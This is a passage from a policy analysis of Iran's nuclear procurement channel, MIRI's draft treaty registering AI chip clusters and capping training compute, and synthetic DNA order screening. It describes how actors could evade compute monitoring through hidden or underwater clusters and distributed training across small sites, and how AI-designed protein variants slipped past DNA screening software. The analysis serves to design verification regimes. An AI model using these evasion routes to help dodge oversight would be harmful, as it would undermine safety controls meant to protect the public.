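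3. If a member objected, the group recommended refusal. Two members could refer the case to the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the whole deal, which then had ten working days to approve it unanimously.
4. The Security Council had five working days to decide, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017).

Iran could therefore see the objections to its purchases and argue against them, but it could not outvote anyone. After delivery, the IAEA had a right to visit the places where Iran used trigger-list items. For dual-use goods, only the exporting country had that right, though it could ask the Joint Commission for experts.

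Albright and Stricker found no reported case of a country making such a visit by mid-2017. They doubted that China, for example, would check its own exporters' sales very carefully. Agencies in the working group's member governments each had only one to five days to review a proposal, which is very little time to investigate an unfamiliar Iranian buyer. Iran had previously used car, oil and dental companies as fronts. Albright and Stricker recommended letting any member of the working group inspect dual-use goods.

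### Fifty-two proposals in nine years

By December 2024, five countries had submitted 52 proposals through the procurement channel, according to the UN Security Council. Officials took an average of 50 calendar days to process each one, close to the maximum allowed without a referral. *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* (Washington Institute, 2018) and *Iranian Nuclear Procurement Faces U.S. Maximum Pressure* (Lincy and Mairson, 2019) give earlier totals.

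| Up to | Proposals | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| June 2019 | 44 | 29 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Governments submitted more than one proposal a month up to June 2018 and then about one every five months. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and was restoring its own sanctions. It no longer sat on the working group, but as a permanent member of the Security Council it still saw the proposals, including the names of the companies involved. Lincy and Mairson suggest that this may have deterred exporters, because applying for permission to trade with Iran meant identifying themselves to a government that might punish them for it.

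There had been few proposals even before that. At a 2017 event described in VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), Behzad Saberi, Iran's representative on the working group, gave some reasons. Banks and companies needed time to learn about the channel, private firms were nervous about dealing with Iran, and Iranian manufacturers had got used to making parts themselves or changing their production lines to avoid needing restricted goods. The Washington Institute agrees that finance was a problem and adds that Iranian buyers had never given up their smuggling networks.

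Some evidence suggests that buyers bypassed the channel. The United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017, including tungsten parts and capacitors. The United States also reported that Iran had received at least 500 tons of aluminium alloys without approval. UN officials, who relied on information from the countries involved and did not examine the metal, could not confirm that it had needed approval. *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update* (Albright and Stricker, 2018) points out that by March 2018 the channel had received no proposals from China, traditionally one of Iran's main illicit suppliers.

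But German intelligence, which had described Iran's illicit buying in 2015 as extensive, saw fewer signs of purchases for the nuclear programme in 2018. Low demand and evasion probably both played a part, but we can't tell from the number of proposals how much each mattered.

The statistics also miss sales that governments stopped informally. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium. Albright and Stricker say the six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal because they would not approve it. A Washington Institute account instead says that Britain blocked an official request. If Albright and Stricker are right, one of the channel's most important refusals is missing from its records.

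### How the channel ended

The deal's negotiators expected that a permanent member of the Security Council might one day protect Iran, so they made sure that no member could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a participant reported "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

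The United States tried this "snapback" in August 2020. Most Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal, and the Council took no action. France, Germany and Britain invoked it on 28 August 2025, when Iran had exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium nearly 50 times over, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia, China and Iran call the step void and say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). The channel has no role on either view, because the old bans have replaced it on the European view and sellers no longer need the Council's approval on the Russian view.

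Reversing the veto protected the sanctions but not the panel of experts meant to monitor them. The Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it.

### How far AI chips resemble nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. A missing chip therefore means a clerical mistake or a real loss, not a measurement error. But nuclear material reveals more about what its owner has done. Inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a chip normally keeps no record of the models it has trained. Shavit's proposed fingerprints are meant to create one.

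Private ownership makes chips harder to track, though many reactors also belong to companies. Governments license reactors and fuel plants and keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks those accounts. Few governments have a comparable system for chips, and Malaysia's register is still a plan. An international chip inspectorate would have to wait for national records or collect data directly from companies.

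The biggest difference between AI chips and nuclear goods is civilian demand. If Malaysia's data centres bought 600,000 AI chips in lots of 1,000, a channel like Iran's would have to approve 600 purchases, more than eleven times as many as the Iran channel handled in nine years. The dual-use list is a closer comparison than the trigger list, since most of its goods go to ordinary factories. Officials manage that trade by setting technical thresholds and leaving each government to license its own exporters, instead of sending every sale to an international committee.

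Half of a stock of plutonium-239 will remain after 24,000 years, so a gap in records from the 1960s still matters. An old stockpile of chips becomes less important each year, so reconstructing past sales is less urgent. But delaying a chip sale hurts the buyer more, because a 50-day review would use up nearly 3% of the life of a chip that stayed useful for five years.

The loss of a few chips is also far less dangerous than the loss of a few kilograms of plutonium. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes tens of thousands of H100s, so a register could lose track of dozens without much harm. But by Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers delivered enough chips in 2024 and 2025 for seven such runs at once, if a single developer could gather them. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given model, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays fairly stable.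 The "significant quantity" of chips that inspectors look for would therefore have to fall every few years.

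## A treaty register of chip clusters: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would require stocks of AI chips to be declared and inspected, much as the IAEA requires for nuclear material. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) safe before someone builds it, and that it could then wipe out humanity. Because a country that stopped alone would soon be overtaken, they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until the safety problems are solved.

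### What members would declare

The register would cover any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would count, as would a single 72-chip Nvidia rack. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of about 253,000, so the threshold is about 1/47 of the 12 million TPP in the US rule on rented computing power. Many university laboratories would have to register, but very few individuals would.

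Each member would have 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the network connections between them. Members would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, a member would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't explain a missing chip by saying that it had failed.

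Members would also have to bring their clusters into monitored sites within the same 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft's timetable for finding the chips doesn't meet that deadline. The timetable, in an appendix, projects that clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents will be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only in the second year. The delay would affect few chips, because most are in a small number of large facilities.

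### New chips and non-members

The treaty's technical body would track each new chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared site. Any factory whose chips couldn't be tracked this way would have to stop making AI chips. A factory could still under-report its output, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, and monitoring the factory's purchases for undeclared materials.

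| Product | Sale to another member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Chipmaking machines | Only if the governing council agrees unanimously | Presumption of denial |

The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country that had left the treaty. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Every country outside the treaty would start out restricted, which gives it a reason to join, whereas under the US Entity List foreign companies can generally buy American goods until officials name them. Non-members could still rent computing power in a member country, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

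Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern and fund the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and employ the specialists. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the minimum size of cluster the treaty covers, or the limits on training, for up to 30 days. Longer changes would need the council's approval.

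The council would have to make all its decisions unanimously, including whether to approve "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft has no safeguard against a veto like the one in the Iran deal. It relies instead on each government's intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns. A companion version on the website If Anyone Builds It assigns the inspections to a single international agency.

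### How quickly a cluster reaches the limits

Nobody can yet predict a model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues set their limits by the amount of computation used. Members would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with exemptions for uses such as medicine. A third limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can withdraw those that companies have already released for anyone to download.

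The cluster threshold is meant to make it impractically slow to break the ban using unregistered chips. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen of them running at half their peak speed, as the draft assumes, do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ per second. They would need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

| Cluster, at half of peak speed | Reporting limit (10²² FLOP) | Ban on further training (10²³ FLOP) | Ban on new models (10²⁴ FLOP) |
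|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 10,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 34 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 H100s, 8-bit numbers | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days |

The draft's estimates use the 8-bit speed, which is twice as fast. Its definition counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who trained with lower-precision numbers would reach the limits sooner. The draft calls a two-year illegal run "somewhat impractical", which is fair for a new model but less so for further training of an existing one, since a legal, unregistered cluster could break the ban on further training in ten weeks.

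The ban on new models is strict by current standards. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The draft sets the limit low partly because the computation needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient, and would allow inspectors to interview researchers and monitor where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban.

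### What inspectors would need

A count of chips doesn't show what they are doing, so members would also have to accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. Inspectors would need:

- **Cameras and seals** that show signs of tampering, to confirm that nobody has moved or rewired the chips.
- **Power and heat meters**, because different kinds of work load a chip differently.
- **Network meters and bandwidth limiters.** Training normally needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can allow one and prevent the other.
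- **Records of the work**, in which the operator declares what the chips have been running.
- **Computers for repeating some of the declared jobs**, to confirm that they produce the declared results.

The IAEA already uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. This equipment mostly checks that material has stayed in place, whereas a chip can switch to forbidden work without moving. Detecting that would require comparing the operator's records with meter readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests part of the idea by measuring the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Its recordings include training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving users. These laboratory measurements on one chip are far from a working system for a site with 100,000 chips.

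If the checks don't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this fallback reliable because power to each monitored site can be cut at a single point. Using it widely would have an enormous economic cost, because the same chips run the AI services that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

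Chips that run existing models may also become dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models then could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. They warned that once models could, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were working on as well as any training. That point now looks much closer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much this automation will speed up AI progress. Inspectors can use network traffic to tell training from ordinary use, but may not be able to use it to tell legal from illegal research.

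### Finding clusters that nobody declared

To find hidden chips, governments would start by making owners report their clusters. They would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, and inspect places where the two didn't match. They would also interview technicians, offer to buy chips, and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign intelligence services would check the results with satellites, electricity data and informers, who could receive asylum.

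Koopmanschap and Barten studied how far such methods can go. They sorted the measures in eight sets of proposals, including MIRI's draft, by three tasks: keeping known sites from breaking the rules, getting new chips into known sites, and finding undeclared sites. For each task, they asked what happens as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Monitoring a known chip is about as hard in a small cluster as in a large one, and new chips come from only a few factories. But finding undeclared sites gets much harder when the computing power needed for a violation falls to around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

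At that size, a data centre draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also poor at identifying the smallest of these sites, because millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use as much power.

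The figure of 10,000 relies mainly on one open analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so how well the program detects sites between 3 and 10 megawatts is largely unknown. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

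Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and concluded that underground or disguised sites on land are likelier. Power and cooling would be manageable underwater, and satellites would probably not see the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians can't easily replace a cable in a sealed capsule. Building the site would also take submarine cables and specialised ships that other countries could track.

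### The gap between 16 and 10,000

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be 625 times the size that members must declare. Running in 16-bit mode at half its peak speed, it could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is 160 times the treaty's limit and nearly a third of the computation used to train Grok 4. Satellites and electricity records therefore can't enforce the ban on their own. Below 10,000 chips, inspectors would depend on sales records and on people willing to talk.

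The sales records are incomplete. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips shipped, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000. Smuggled chips are likely to be among the hardest to trace, because the paperwork lists the wrong buyer.

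If members tracked all new production, they would have to find the hidden stock only once. But the treaty would ban the design of better chips and might cap production, so hidden H100s would remain useful until they broke down.

A low threshold has some value even if inspectors can't find every cluster above it. An inspector who found 500 undeclared chips would not have to prove what the chips had been used for, since having them would be a violation. If members had to declare only clusters above 10,000 chips, the owner of 9,000 could legally leave them undeclared and then use them to break the training ban in under three days. Inspectors would need evidence from inside the building to catch the owner.

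Challenge inspections are meant to resolve suspicions about particular sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and in the meantime other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts, so inspectors would need accurate information about which ones to visit.

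### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might not need a large hidden cluster, because distributed training can spread the work across small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange their changes over the internet and average them. The original draft already treated chips as one cluster if they were "networked to perform workloads together", so it would have prohibited this. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to show that it belonged to a network.

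*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI paper, estimates how much hardware it would take to pass legal compute thresholds by training across many small sites. Its simulator extends the efficiency losses measured in published experiments to larger models and more sites, assuming ordinary internet connections, no more than 16 H100-equivalents per site, and up to two years of training. In these simulations, hardware worth $1.6 million could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and $31 million could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Reaching the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's AI law would take $3.8 billion.

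The last figure overstates what an evader would gain. Small sites can't hold a very large model in memory, so the developer would have to overtrain a smaller one. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. The forecast is also uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and most of the measurements come from much smaller ones. It is more certain that small sites can pass 10²⁴ FLOP, since one unregistered cluster could do so alone in two years, and two together would need little more than a year even with some loss of efficiency.

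In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, because an evader could have chosen older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. A group of chips now also counts as a cluster if its high-speed memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total on 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who could report it. The memory limit does much less against a small breach, since two sites with 16 H100s each stay within it.

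Rahman considers limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic ineffective, and prefers a register of chips, rewards for informers, and inspections. Distributed training wastes computing power, so an evader needs more chips, which are harder to keep unrecorded. But the draft asks members only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips outside registered clusters. The threat from small sites therefore strengthens the case for recording every advanced chip, as the domestic proposals would, instead of only those in larger clusters.

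### What happens to a member that cheats

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

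Because the council decides unanimously, it could not rule against the United States or China without the accused government's vote. Any member with "credible evidence" could take protective action, which the council would review afterwards. Other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as provocation. That promise is hard to believe if the target is an American or Chinese data centre, and the two countries would probably rely more on mutual fear than on the treaty.

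Scher and colleagues reply that governments would attack a project they thought could end humanity whether or not a treaty allowed it. Clear rules might deter such projects and make it harder to use the danger as a pretext for an ordinary war. They cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Since those strikes, however, inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's uranium stock. Bombing a data centre could similarly leave nobody able to account for the chips inside it or elsewhere in the country.

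A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The institute acknowledges this problem and mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

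### Objections and the authors' replies

The treaty would require governments to locate computers, inspect training data and monitor researchers' employment, and a repressive government could use these powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence threatens freedom more, because the people who controlled it, perhaps fewer than ten, could gain unmatched power. They also propose narrow legal powers and more transparency. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Fist and colleagues want governments to prepare to slow some AI research if necessary, but they oppose creating any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. They favour research into verification technology, which would keep a treaty possible without committing anyone to it.

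A halt would stop new general models from improving medicine, science and the economy. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could approve specialised training for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The authors accept the remaining loss because they think that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Researchers disagree about that chance. In a 2023 survey that the authors cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI that beats humans at every task. Fist and colleagues report that AI now regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics, so a halt would give up more today than when the draft appeared.

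Before a monitored run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, which could expose its secrets. The draft would limit the risk by keeping the review at the developer's site, logging access and stopping inspectors from taking data away. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, so the draft's confidentiality rules would offer little protection against the council's own members. A French or Indian company would have to trust both governments with its secrets, while its own government might have no vote on the council.

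MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could stop countries that refuse to join from catching up. This is plausible for now, since nearly every advanced chip depends on a few companies in potential member countries. It would be less plausible if training needed far fewer chips.

MIRI agrees that neither Washington nor Beijing was willing to sign in 2025, but its *Summary* (2026) argues that many policies lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. There has been some movement since. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The danger of an AI catastrophe was also at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow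 down AI* (2026).

It is easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to agree on what each country should give up. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees the opposite problem, that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The draft would set the same limits for both countries, but American companies would begin the halt with far more chips and the models they had already trained. Salib therefore argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

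A different kind of halt might be easier to check. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article in Mint by members of a research group, proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved models. Older chips would gradually go out of use. The article accepts that it may be impossible to detect a small model trained on a single computer, and focuses on training well beyond today's frontier, which it says would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Sites of that size are much easier to find than the clusters in MIRI's register, but the approach would allow many training runs that MIRI considers too risky.

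MIRI also suggests that governments adopt its draft in stages. In the first, the United States and China would each track the chips on their own territory, share limited information, and promise not to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Next, they would tell each other about large training runs. After that, they would start to negotiate limits on training and test inspection methods together.

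## Orders for synthetic DNA: screening both the goods and the buyer

Governments could use chip registers to find out who is able to build a dangerous AI model. The registers would not stop someone who already has a capable model and wants to act on its advice. In biology, that person would still need physical materials, such as synthetic DNA, because an AI system supplies only information. Scientists order synthetic DNA by sending a company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company mails them the molecule.

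Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that generative AI is now relevant to nearly every step in developing a biological weapon, from idea to design and testing. They still regard synthesis as the main place to stop misuse, because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

The same reasoning brought DNA orders into AI policy. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) used that document to present screening DNA orders as a way to manage AI's risks. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have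 an interest in such a duty because it would move part of the work of preventing misuse to another industry, but leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed too.

Screening can't close every route to a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

### What a seller checks

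*Screening State of Play* describes the usual procedure, based on 18 interviews with DNA companies and others in the field:

1. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The company checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a trustworthy organisation. Some companies do this before they accept any order.
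3. If either check raises a doubt, a member of staff reviews the order and asks the customer about its purpose, safety arrangements and any export licence.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA combines a control list for the goods with a know-your-customer check on the buyer. Companies and others told the US government that the largest cost of screening is the expert staff who review false alarms, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. DNA has become much cheaper to make, so this review takes up a growing share of the price.

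Screening buyers is harder than screening the DNA they order. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of rules from 2024. All four expect companies to verify every customer's identity, and to look into the customer's legitimacy and purpose when an order contains a sequence of concern. In practice, the evidence is often poor. Most countries publish no sanctions list of their own, and different people share names, especially after transliteration. Researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which look suspicious. Customers asked about their purpose often write only "research purposes".

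Even a full answer may not help much. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering had to assess sequences from several unrelated organisms, and came away with new respect for the people who do this professionally. The buyer may also be ordering for a whole laboratory, so the company may never check the person who uses the DNA.

US officials considered keeping central lists of approved and restricted customers when they revised their guidance, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. They instead recommended that customers declare sequences of concern and prove their legitimacy when they order.

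### Who keeps the lists of sequences

| Keeper | What it keeps | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA companies | Their own lists, which many developed separately | The company itself |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | A database of restricted pathogens, updated every year | Its members |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva | A screening tool called the Common Mechanism, and forms for checking customers | Any seller |
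| Governments | Lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and of goods that need export licences | Sellers under their laws |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency | A list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, under a policy of November 2026 | Screening services that NIST has verified |

Because companies wrote their lists separately, one may flag an order that another would fill. The definitions are also vague. The 2024 US framework first covered sequences that best match a regulated organism. From 13 October 2026 it was also due to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever their source. Ram described this as a shift from resemblance to function. Eleven days before the change, Ram noted that the promised guidance had not appeared (*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2026).

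### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

AI can design a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a rather different sequence. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began working with David Baker of the University of Washington to test whether screening would catch such proteins. They submitted AI-designed versions of one toxin to four DNA companies, and nearly all the versions passed the screening, The Tech (2025) reports. A White House biosecurity official who saw the early paper advised them not to distribute it.

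The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), tested four screening systems, and thousands of AI-designed variants went undetected. The team then worked with the systems' developers on updates, after which the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function.

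All of this took place on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the study did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The developers released their fixes before the paper came out. Some of the study's authors work on screening tools, which made quick repairs possible but also meant that developers helped to assess their own fixes. The 97% applies to the design software of the time, and newer software may require another round of updates, which would need funding.

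Wittmann and colleagues withheld the most sensitive data and code from the published paper. IBBIS controls access to this material, which is sorted by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want it must explain who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and reviewers then decide. This process is much like the check on a flagged DNA order.

### The law in late 2026

In most countries the main binding rules are export controls. More than 50 countries have controls that make screening necessary, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, but they penalise a company only if officials find that it sent dangerous genetic material abroad without a licence. They generally don't require companies to screen domestic orders.

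The 2024 US framework required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders, and companies certified their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days and to look beyond federally funded research. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

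The new policy will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, sets out the policy's main requirements. An approved company must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening service that NIST has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST tests of screening services and sellers will replace self-certification. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a laboratory, must block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

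According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. The penalties fall on buyers, so a laboratory that uses an unapproved supplier can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

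That is a strong incentive for universities, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to depend on a federal grant. The policy can affect that person only if companies extend the same checks to all customers. Companies that serve both federally funded and private customers may do so for convenience, but those with only private customers have little reason to. The policy also doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and NIST's work depends on funding that may not arrive.

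Several other measures would go further or cover other places.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, US Senate | All companies that sell synthetic DNA | Introduced in January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197, US House | Companies selling within or from the United States | In committee since August 2026 |
| UK guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | In place since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |

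Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar sponsor the Senate bill. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make companies screen their orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing security tools (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill early in 2027. A narrower bill, the House's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support NIST's work on screening.

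The EU proposal has the heaviest penalty, a fine of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and national authorities would audit sellers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could also have wide effects abroad, because US buyers purchase 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want their business. They warn that compliance costs may favour large companies over small ones.

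### When a refused buyer tries the next seller

Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes the present arrangement as largely a matter of trust in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, and a competitor that skips it may win the order. A refused customer can therefore look for a less strict seller. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, and the largest companies generally screen.

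Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep bad actors from working out which companies are lax. The American list of approved suppliers makes this second aim harder to achieve because anyone can see which companies are missing, though a company that screens carefully may be missing only because it has no federally funded customers.

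We can use a simple model to estimate how much sharing refusals could help. Suppose a buyer places an order that every seller should refuse, and tries up to three sellers at random. Each seller that screens catches the order 90% of the time. With a shared record, once one seller refuses, every other seller that screens refuses too.

| Sellers that screen | Chance that the order succeeds without a shared record | With a shared record |
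|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 54% |
| 100% | 27% | 10% |

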